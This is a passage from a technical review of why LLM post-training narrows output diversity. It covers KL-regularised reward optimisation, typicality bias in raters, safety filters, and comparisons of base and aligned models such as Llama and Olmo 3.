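Since collapse follows from the objective, a different objective can avoid it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but improbable answers just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. They prove that the best model under this constraint differs from the ordinary optimum only in the share of each perspective, and the mix of answers within each perspective stays the same. In the 60:40 example with β = 0.1, a developer could hold hopeful endings at exactly 60%. This would lower the average reward by about 0.16 but would not reduce safety, because both endings are safe.

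### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Collapse by design* takes the reward gaps as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose typicality bias as a source of these gaps. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so raters systematically favour conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues formalise this bias, report finding it in preference datasets, and argue that it plays a central role in mode collapse. Their remedy is the prompting method named in the title. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the bias appears even between equally correct answers.

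A simple version of the argument takes the reference model's own probability as a measure of familiarity. Let the reward be the answer's real quality *q* plus a bonus for familiarity, with a number α for the strength of the bias:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

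Among equally good answers, training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the reference model gives the story's family one of three backgrounds in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and all three make equally good stories. With α = β the power is 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. The smallest group appears about four fifths less often, even though no rater objected to it.

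Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to those that blame the algorithm. In this derivation, however, the size of the effect depends on α/β, so a slight bias in the data has a large effect only when the penalty is weak. The bias also doesn't depend on whether raters are judging safety. It would appear when they judge prose style or summaries of Reddit posts, and Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity in that summarization task. If typicality bias is the main cause of collapse, removing the safety data from post-training would restore little of the lost diversity.

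### The ideal safety filter

An ideal safety filter deletes every unsafe answer and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to one. With *A*(*x*) for the set of acceptable answers, as before,

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A(x) \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } A(x),$$

and every other answer gets probability zero. Suppose 4% of a model's stories contain a usable drug recipe, 6% are harmless stories in which the family moves away, and 3% are about pigeons. Filtering divides the harmless shares by 0.96, which gives 6.25% and 3.125%. The odds between them are still two to one, as they are between any two safe answers, because the filter divides all of them by the same number.

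Reward training can come arbitrarily close to this filter. If all safe answers get the same reward and every unsafe answer gets a much lower one, the odds formula implies that unsafe answers become vanishingly rare, while the odds between safe answers stay the same for any β. Of all models that never give an unsafe answer, the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference model, so the KL penalty favours it. Nothing in the mathematics therefore requires a model to lose variety among its harmless stories in order to stop supplying recipes.

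The same reasoning helps separate the effect of safety from that of the other aims of post-training. If the total reward is a helpfulness score *h* plus a safety score *s*, then exp((*h* + *s*)/β) equals exp(*h*/β) × exp(*s*/β), so each score contributes its own factor to the odds. When *s* is the same for all safe answers, its factor cancels, and helpfulness alone causes any narrowing among them. This separation is exact only when the total reward is the sum of the two scores. A single reward model fitted to a mixture of both kinds of data, like the one Janiak and colleagues trained, does not necessarily separate in this way.

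### How safety training could still narrow safe answers

In practice, safe answers rarely all get the same safety score. A reward model may score the story with the drug-dealing cousin slightly lower than the one about the pigeons, even when neither contains a recipe. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and turns an even split into 88% for the pigeon story. A group's share of stories can shrink the same way. If 20% of the stories are about immigrant families and the reward model scores each of these 0.05 lower, for example because they mention police, their share falls to about 13%. Safety training would have caused these losses, but a score that only separated safe answers from unsafe ones would avoid them.

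Safety training can also reduce diversity through the choice of β. Suppose 99% of raters reject a story with a recipe in it, and such stories make up 4% of the output. Training with β = 1 brings them down to about 0.04%. A developer who finds this too high might halve β, which brings them down to about 0.0004% but also amplifies every other preference among raters. The hopeful ending that 60% of raters liked would rise from 60% of stories to 69%, and further reductions in β would take it towards 98%. In this case the wish for more safety does cause the loss of bleak endings, but the loss is a side effect rather than a trade-off, because the developer could have enlarged the penalty for unsafe answers and left β alone.

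A more serious limitation of the formula is that it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so training on one request can alter answers to others. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which one answer expressed, for instance, individualism and the other collectivism, and always trained towards the same side. They excluded questions about work and family from the training data, but the models' default answers shifted about as strongly on these two topics as on the trained ones. The answers also shifted when the models responded in their own words. With more training, the models became worse at taking the opposing side when instructed to.

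This partly supports Dhingra's assertion that training for one objective has consequences elsewhere. The questions about work and family concerned the same values as the training questions, whereas drug recipes and plots about pigeons are much less closely related. Dierking and colleagues also used deliberately one-sided training, and they say it isn't meant to represent released models, which learn from many objectives at once.

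An experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason for doubt, because its reward was close to an ideal filter. The researchers asked a Llama model for random characters with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward was 1 for an answer in the right data format and 0 otherwise, so it didn't favour any name over another. Before this training, the model already called more than 10% of its characters Astrid. By the filter argument, training should have left the relative odds of the names unchanged. Instead, ordinary DPO made the output less diverse, especially when it used fresh answers generated by the model as it changed.

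One likely reason is that the DPO training used only pairs of a valid and an invalid answer. A model can bring its error on such pairs close to zero by making invalid answers very improbable, however it divides the remaining probability among the names. If a name becomes rarer by accident, little in the training restores it. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly note that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, putting all the probability on one of several equally rewarded answers is optimal. Their experiment shows that equal rewards can fail to preserve variety in practice, but it used one prompt and a rule about format, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in safety training.

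### Learning from example refusals

Supervised fine-tuning on example refusals has no reward to maximise. With unlimited data, the best the model can do is reproduce the distribution of the examples. Skobelev and colleagues studied whether learning from limited data makes a model too uniform. They measure sameness by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

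$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

A 60:40 split between two endings has a collision probability of 0.52, and a 98:2 split has one of about 0.96.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse. They compare the model's collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers are the same, with the target's. The expected difference is the sum of three terms. The first two, random variation between training runs and the square of the average error, raise the model's collision probability and so make its answers less diverse. The third depends on whether the average error adds probability to answers that are already common in the target, and it can be positive or negative. They also show that the difference is never larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model, so a model that learns the target well must come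 close to the target's diversity.

They tested this by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically produced matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. When they fine-tuned on human-written programs instead, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

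Learning the training data accurately does not preserve diversity if the examples are uniform. If every refusal in the safety data is the same sentence, a model that learns the data perfectly will refuse with that sentence. This does little harm when the request is dangerous, but if the model also refuses harmless requests, the repeated sentence lowers its diversity score even when the stories it writes are as varied as before. More varied refusals would raise the score without helping users, who need fewer false refusals.

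### Filters that make more mistakes on one group

Real filters remove some safe answers along with the unsafe ones. Suppose the answers are all harmless stories, and a certain group appears in 10% of them. The filter removes 20% of the stories with the group and 5% of the others. Of every 1,000 stories, it keeps 80 of the 100 with the group and 855 of the other 900. The group's share falls from 10% to 80/935, or about 8.6%.

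What matters here is the difference between the error rates. A filter that wrongly removed 20% of all stories would be much worse for users but would leave the group at exactly 10%. In general, if the filter wrongly removes a fraction *e*₁ of the group's stories and *e*₂ of the rest, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-e_1}{1-e_2}.$$

In the example, each round of filtering multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If a developer trains each new model only on the previous model's filtered stories, the share falls to about 7.3% after the second round of filtering, 6.2% after the third and 2% after the tenth.

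The example assumes that each round completely replaces the training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports theoretical results that full replacement makes the variance of a model's output collapse, whatever the model's size, whereas adding generated text to the original data can keep training stable. In the example, if original stories with the group at 10% always made up half of the training data, the group's share would level off at about 8.7%. The paper also cites an argument that marginalised communities may experience such a collapse earlier, because they tend to occupy sparsely covered parts of the data. The rates of 20% and 5% are invented, and real rates have to come from audits that measure the effects of filters by group.

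### Assumptions and testable predictions

The formula for the optimum is a theorem, so experiments can only test whether real training meets its assumptions closely enough for the predictions to hold. The formula assumes full optimisation, but developers often stop training early, which leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the mismatch with raters' preferences without removing it, because the model is still moving towards the same target. The formula also assumes one fixed reward, but developers may use several or update them during training. Finally, it assumes that training on one prompt does not affect the answers to another, but Dierking and colleagues' results contradict this for questions about the same values.

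The prediction about β is the easiest to check. From the same starting point, halving β should square the factor by which training changes the odds between two answers. Dierking and colleagues found that weakening the penalty, which means lowering β, made models harder to steer away from the trained side in both RLHF and DPO. This matches the predicted direction but doesn't test the size of the change. If halving β left the factor unchanged even after long training, the formula would be a poor description of real training.

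The sharpest test for safety training would use a reward that gives every safe answer the same score. If harmless stories still became less varied than under identical training without the safety reward, then real training would not be acting as an ideal filter, and the likely cause would be spillover or imperfect optimisation. With an ordinary safety reward, which scores safe answers unevenly, the lowest-scoring stories should be the ones that disappear. Losses unrelated to the scores would again suggest spillover.

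If typicality bias, the preference for familiar answers, is the main cause of lost variety, a model should lose less variety when developers select preference pairs so that the preferred answer is, on average, no more familiar than the rejected one. If training on filtered text changes a group's share mainly through wrongful removals, equalising the filter's error rates across groups should stop the change, even if the filter still removes as many harmless stories overall.

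## Comparisons of released models before and after alignment

The formula for the optimum predicts that post-training will often narrow a model's answers, whether or not the training is meant to improve safety. Some developers publish both a base model and the chat model they built from it, so researchers can give both models the same task and compare their answers.

### Narrower answers to the same request

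In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B. Mohammadi attributes the differences between them to training meant to reduce bias and toxicity. In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers came from many countries, ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70, and covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, were all aged 28 to 35, and covered six personality types.

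Mohammadi says that demographic diversity isn't the subject of the study, but this experiment directly measures which groups appear. About 80% of the customers the base model invented were men, while almost all of the chat model's were women. The total variation distance from an even gender split is about 0.3 for the base model and nearly 0.5 for the chat model. If training to remove bias caused this shift, it made the gender balance worse, so "the price of debiasing", the phrase in the paper's subtitle, is an odd description of the lost diversity.

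Two more experiments used plain text continuation. In the first, Mohammadi had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times (Hopper was a programming pioneer). On a scale based on shared words, the average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose biographies fell into four clusters. In the second, which used a story about a start-up's chief executive, Mohammadi measured the entropy of the five most probable next tokens, which runs from 0 when one token is certain to 2.32 bits when all five are equally likely. Entropy averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model.

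Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. In one of its biographies Hopper graduates from "the University of New York", while in one of the chat model's she correctly graduates from Vassar College. Such mistakes might not matter in fiction, but they mean the gap in similarity overstates how much useful variety the chat model lost.

Later models show the same general pattern. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama-3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four post-trained versions of each: Meta's Llama-Instruct and three from Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe. One Tulu version had only supervised fine-tuning, one had DPO, and one had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

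West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but their answers were spread much more evenly. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models. West and Potts suggest that the bias may begin in the base model and that post-training exaggerates it. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, as in the formula for typicality bias, would have this effect.

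They also had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. In hide-and-seek the model picks one of seven hiding places, and a program that can see the model's probabilities searches the likeliest one. In rock paper scissors a similar program plays the best reply to the model's likeliest move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Version of Llama-3.1 | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
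|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tulu, DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 | −36.9 | −50.1 |
| Perfectly random player | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 | 0 |

The base model does best in every column, and the Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning always does better than the other two. Preference optimisation therefore seems to add to the loss of diversity. Picking a hiding place has nothing to do with avoiding harmful output, so if safety data contributed, its effect must have extended well beyond the requests it was meant for.

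### Random variation and different people

The Tulu models looked better when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from this range most often contains three repeats, as did the base model's sequences, while the post-trained versions most often produced none. A model that never repeats a number has only two left to choose from by the tenth draw, so the process is very predictable despite the even totals.

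Counts of social groups can mislead in the same way. A model asked for ten families in one answer might give them ten different backgrounds, but give the same background every time when ten users each ask for one family. Mohammadi generated customers one at a time partly to keep them independent of each other.

A model can also vary at random without representing different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated the two by asking each simulated person the same question twice. They used 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and asked which colour the person most associated with each. They then compared how far a person's two choices lay apart with how far apart different people's choices lay:

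$$d = \frac{|\Delta E_{\text{within}} - \Delta E_{\text{between}}|}{\sqrt{2}},$$

averaged over people and words, where Δ*E* is the perceived distance between two colours. Suppose a person's own two choices typically differ by 10 units and two people's choices differ by 30. The score is then about 14, because people are fairly consistent but differ from each other. If both distances are 30, the score is zero. The answers are as varied as before, but they might as well all come from one erratic person.

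Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, mostly comparing a model trained to follow instructions with one that had also been through preference optimisation. In four of the pairs, the preference judgments came from another AI model instead of from people. They had to drop two models from the colour task because too many answers were invalid. One of these was the Llama-2 base model, the only true base model in the study. Human participants scored 15.82, far above every model. In the remaining data, preference optimisation lowered the score by about 0.5 on average. This effect is statistically clear but, taken at face value, is only about 3% of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people already existed before preference optimisation.

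Murthy and colleagues' second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models were well below this, and preference optimisation lowered the estimate by a further 0.08 on average, although the pair built on Google's Gemma didn't fit the pattern well in either task. Unlike people, the models didn't vary more about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers treat politics as an important target for alignment. But they report this pattern for the models in general, including those without preference optimisation, so the explanation is doubtful.

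Describing a person in the prompt raised diversity surprisingly little. Murthy and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a person of a given race, gender, age, home town and occupation, but putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia before the question raised diversity more. In one small exception to people's greater diversity, some models, both with and without the extra preference training, chose a wider range of tones for the word "skin" than people, who mostly chose light ones.

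### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts also had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each model, with separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. If the three models were equally original, the chance of a given model winning on all four topics would be about 1 in 81, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on very few poems. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems usually ranked low, although it wrote the preferred poem on one topic.

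The typical reader's taste may explain much of the change. If raters choose pleasant texts over original ones, preference optimisation will make a model's writing more pleasant and less original, even if every text they compare is harmless. Mohammadi's coffee-machine reviews fit this account, since a negative review isn't unsafe but raters may well like it less. On a scale from −1 to +1, the sentiment of the base model's reviews ranged from −0.75 to 0.97, while the chat model's were nearly all close to +1.

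Even Mohammadi's illustration of how RLHF causes collapse involves no safety judgment. A model chooses between two names for a chatbot, "Jeepiti" and "Chats and Giggles", which earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.4. After a few simplified training updates, the probability of the first name rises from 50% to 93%. Mohammadi also reports that Meta trained Llama-2 with a KL penalty weight β of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Under the same assumptions as in the hopeful-endings example, a 60% preference would multiply the odds of the preferred response by about 4 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.01. A penalty this weak could therefore allow collapse without any contribution from safety.

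### Whose views the answers match

Users may also want a model to take a particular side on matters of opinion. According to Murthy and colleagues, an early study by Santurkar and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), found that models failed to reproduce social groups' survey answers even when told to answer as members of those groups. Dierking and colleagues list *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) among the studies that found post-training concentrated models on a single perspective. They point out that much of this literature, including Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), examines models' answers to neutral prompts. Those answers can't show whether a model can still express another view when asked.

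Dierking and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of loss. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts mostly express one perspective. In loss of in-context steerability, explicit instructions to take another perspective work less well. For example, one of their questions asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. A model that always recommended a detailed plan by default, but still made a good case for an open itinerary to a traveller who wanted one, would have a collapsed default and full steerability, which would suit most users.

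Their study is a controlled training experiment, and by "base model" they mean the model before their own training. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, so at least one starting point was already a finished commercial model. They trained each model separately towards each side of six cultural disagreements, which gave twelve training runs per model.

Dierking and colleagues measured both losses on questions that the models hadn't seen in training. Default collapse is the share of questions on which the model gives the trained side's answer the higher probability when it isn't told which side to take. Steerability is the share on which it follows instructions in both directions. This is a strict standard, because a model that always picks the trained side scores zero even though it complies with half of the instructions. They also removed the answer options and let the models write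 freely. Another AI model then rated each text from 1 to 7 for how far it took the relevant side. They measured recognition by asking which of two answers matches a described perspective.

The results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning were:

| Measure | Before training | After training towards one side | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
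| Follows instructions in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: leaning to the trained side by default (4 is balanced) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Free text: following instructions, both directions averaged | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The 50% is an average over runs towards opposite sides, so the model may still have begun with a view on each issue. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also showed both losses on multiple-choice questions after supervised fine-tuning, as did GPT-4.1 mini after DPO and Llama-3.1 after RLHF.

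The fall from 88% to 0.9% overstates the loss. In free text, Llama-3.1 still partly followed instructions to take the untrained side. Its average rating fell from 6.3 to 5.1, where 4 would mean that the text ignored the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini stayed highly steerable in free text until the last two checkpoints of its training, when it declined. A user asking for an essay would therefore have noticed much less change than one asking for a choice between A and B.

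**Weaker penalties and divided raters.** The RLHF runs partly confirm the formula's prediction. When the simulated raters were unanimous, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions with a penalty weight β of 0.2, 69% with 0.05 and 92% with 0.001 (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of β). When the raters were split 75 to 25, the model trained with the weakest penalty still chose the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, so the minority's view nearly disappeared. With a 55 to 45 split, it did so on 70%, which still underrepresented the minority.

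Steerability matched the prediction less well. In multiple choice it fell faster with a weaker penalty, but in free text the models with a fairly strong penalty ended up the least steerable, with an average rating of 4.3 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.4 at β = 0.001. The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable than they look, because on average the trained models put only about 40% or less of their probability on the two answer letters, and the score ignores the rest. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't estimate how much the results vary between runs.

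**Why models fail to take the other side.** A model may fail to take the other side because it no longer distinguishes the two sides' answers, or because it distinguishes them but still gives its default answer. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the first. They then trained the collapsed Llama models only to recognise which answer belonged to which side. Steerability returned to 95%, while the trained side remained the default on 90% of questions. The loss of steerability was therefore reversible and separate from the default, which makes it a side effect in the sense used here. They caution that the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may have come from practice on similar wording.

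Results on opinion surveys were more mixed. Dierking and colleagues took 719 political questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before the new training, the model gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the test questions and followed instructions in both directions, the measure of steerability, on only 46%. Training towards one of the groups raised that group's share of the default answers to 93% and lowered steerability to 31%, even as recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, so further post-training left the model better at expressing different groups' views on request than it had been at the start.

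The closest evidence on released models that Dierking and colleagues cite is *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2026), which found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks. They also cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which, during instruction tuning, models first relied more, and then less, on information in the prompt that contradicted memorised facts. A moderate amount of post-training may therefore make a model easier to steer.

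### Everything that changes between two released models

A base model and its chat version differ in safety data, helpfulness data, conversation format and usually how researchers prompt them. For Llama-2, Meta combined the scores of a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model into one reward. Researchers therefore can't tell from comparing the chat model with the base model how much of the loss of nationalities or personality types came from the helpfulness score, the safety score or the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning.

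The chat template can easily distort comparisons of models before and after alignment. Chat models receive each request inside a fixed layout, with special markers that show which words come from the user and where the assistant's answer begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that this template by itself reduces output diversity. The experiments gave the same models the same kind of task in several formats, including the full template, the same layout with meaningless markers, and a version with only plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". For generated news articles, the measures included how much the texts varied in length and number of sentences. Because the model doesn't change between formats, any difference in variety must come from the prompt.

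Comparisons usually apply a chat template only to the chat model. West and Potts, for example, formatted each prompt to suit the model, so some of the difference they attribute to alignment may come from the template. The template's influence can be counted as an effect of post-training, since its markers have no special role until developers train a model on conversations that contain them. But it isn't an effect of safety training, because a model trained only on conversations about recipes and holiday plans would learn the same template.

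The chat template can't be the only cause, because Mohammadi gave both Llama-2 models the bare words "Grace Hopper was", and the chat model's biographies were still more alike. Some of Murthy and colleagues' pairs also avoid the change from plain text to chat. They compared Openchat, already a chat model, with Starling, which another team made by training Openchat further on preferences. A difference between these two models suggests that the preference training had an effect. But they didn't vary how much of the preference data concerned harm, so the difference could come from judgments about harm, tone or length.

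Dierking and colleagues avoid these problems by starting from one model and changing only the training signal, but their signal was a set of cultural values. The same design could test safety training if researchers replaced the cultural questions with harmful requests and refusals. They could then check whether a model trained only to refuse requests for drug recipes had also become worse at arguing for an open itinerary when a traveller asked for one.

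## Training experiments that measure output diversity

To find out which part of post-training makes a model's answers less varied, researchers have to train models themselves or test copies saved after each stage.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues measured how RLHF affects output diversity. They compared models that had only had supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also had reinforcement learning, all built on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. For one comparison, they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and fitted the reward model to about 64,000 judgments by paid annotators, who used a list of quality criteria to choose the better of two summaries. For the other, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a project on following general instructions. They then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1.

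The RLHF models gave better answers, including on unfamiliar material such as news articles, but their 16 answers to the same prompt were much more alike. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were more alike too. Preference optimisation can therefore reduce diversity even when it isn't aimed at safety. But Kirk and colleagues measured only the loss after supervised fine-tuning, so their result excludes any diversity lost during that step. This omission could matter a good deal, because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the supervised and reward-based steps affect different kinds of diversity.

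### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model. The 15 tasks included summarization, math, coding, story writing and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so its answers probably varied less than they would in normal use.

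The checkpoints belong to three lines of training. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their examples come from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the third line, RL-Zero, developers apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage in average embedding distance (SBERT), as a percentage of the base model's score:

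| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines, Think and Instruct, end with nearly the same output diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early fall in the Think line to its narrow data, since two related models wrote all the example answers. DPO then had little diversity left to remove. The Instruct line still had some when it reached DPO, and lost more of it at that stage.

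The Instruct line's supervised training started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so the two lines are not independent tests. Diversity fell to 38% of the base level, then rose to 62% as the model learned from more varied examples, leaving the Instruct line with a 38% loss. A model can therefore regain much of its lost diversity through further post-training, although part of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model on something new.

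None of these figures isolates the effect of safety training. Karouzos and colleagues classify the stages by training method and by the source of the answers, but isolating that effect would also require knowing how much of each stage's data dealt with harmful requests. Even an exact count would be only a rough guide, because a thousand refusals may change a model's stories more or less than a thousand solved arithmetic problems. The DPO results suggest that the subject of the prompts was not decisive. Both lines drew their DPO prompts from the same pool, yet DPO removed 4 points of diversity in one line and 23 in the other. The Instruct line also had some extra preference pairs, but the gap more likely reflects how much variety each model had left to lose.

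### Stories and contested questions

On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of about 6.9, meaning they were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. When another AI model compared single stories, it chose theirs over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues warn that AI judges have known weaknesses on creative work, but a gap this large probably reflects a real improvement, at least in coherence. The trained models are better for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a novelist who wants ten starting points.

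The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. Its EAD score, which counts distinct words and phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The contradiction score stayed slightly above 1 for both finished models, so the stories still differed in some details.

To measure diversity on contested values, Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. The Think model's diversity fell by 78% on these prompts. They describe tasks of this kind as having suffered the steepest collapse, but their detailed results show an equally steep fall of about 80% on XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles. This suggests that the main cause was something that affects every kind of prompt, such as the uniform style of the example answers. If the main cause were safety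 training, sensitive questions should have lost far more variety than news summaries. Nearly all of the Think model's loss on PRISM came during supervised fine-tuning, as did more than four fifths of the Instruct model's.

The two finished models had almost the same embedding diversity on PRISM, but only the Think model's answers still contradicted each other on balance. Since contradictions can be mere inconsistency, the Think model's better score may be of no use to a user who wants to hear several views.

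### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, and nobody should regret that part of the loss. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated it from the rest by comparing embedding diversity across all answers (*D*ₐ) with that across the correct ones (*D*꜀). The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is then

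$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}.$$

Suppose a base model has a diversity score of 0.30 across all its answers and 0.20 across the correct ones, and training lowers these to 0.12 and 0.11. Diversity has fallen by 0.18 overall but by only 0.09 among correct answers. Half of the loss is reduced variety among correct answers, and the other half comes from wrong answers that the model no longer gives.

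Narrowing among correct answers accounted for about 83% of the loss of diversity on a test of following precise instructions (such as keeping to a word limit), 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on a second set. The embeddings may miss some narrowing in code. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, the Think model's solutions to the second set of programming problems were fairly uniform.

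Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so an unknown number of the texts lost in the drop from 6.9 stories to 2.6 were failures, such as texts that drift off the subject or aren't stories at all. Human readers could estimate how many by discarding the answers no writer would use and scoring the rest.

### Reinforcement learning on its own

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, although their training had no KL penalty. With β = 0, the optimal model puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but only for prompts where the reward applies, and training mostly rewarded outputs such as correct sums and working code. On stories, the six models scored between 0.52 and 0.55, against 0.54 for the base model.

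Intensive training on one kind of request barely changed the variety of unrelated stories, which bears on the spillover argument. If refusal training worked the same way, a model could learn to refuse requests for drug recipes without its stories becoming less varied. However, three of the six models lost about half of their diversity on general everyday instructions, so some spillover did occur. Another reason for caution is that the RL-Zero models also stayed close to the base model in quality. Their stories won only about half of the comparisons with it, and they solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model.

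Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives to the kind of problem it trains on. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and rewarded every correct solution equally. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions (one minus the collision probability). For a model with 3 billion parameters, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem and three training algorithms. The number of programming problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

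The proposed explanation for the loss is a feedback loop. A solution that is slightly more common at the start appears more often among the model's attempts, so it is rewarded more often and becomes more common still, while rare solutions seldom appear and so are seldom reinforced. Even though the rewards are equal, learning from its own samples pushes the model towards the solutions it already produces most. A safety reward that treated all safe answers alike might therefore still make the model's answers more uniform, at least on the prompts used in safety training.

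The two sets of results are compatible. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested models on new problems of the kind they had trained on and counted exact solutions. Karouzos and colleagues averaged over 15 mostly different tasks and used embeddings, which can be nearly identical for distinct solutions.

### Where the example answers come from

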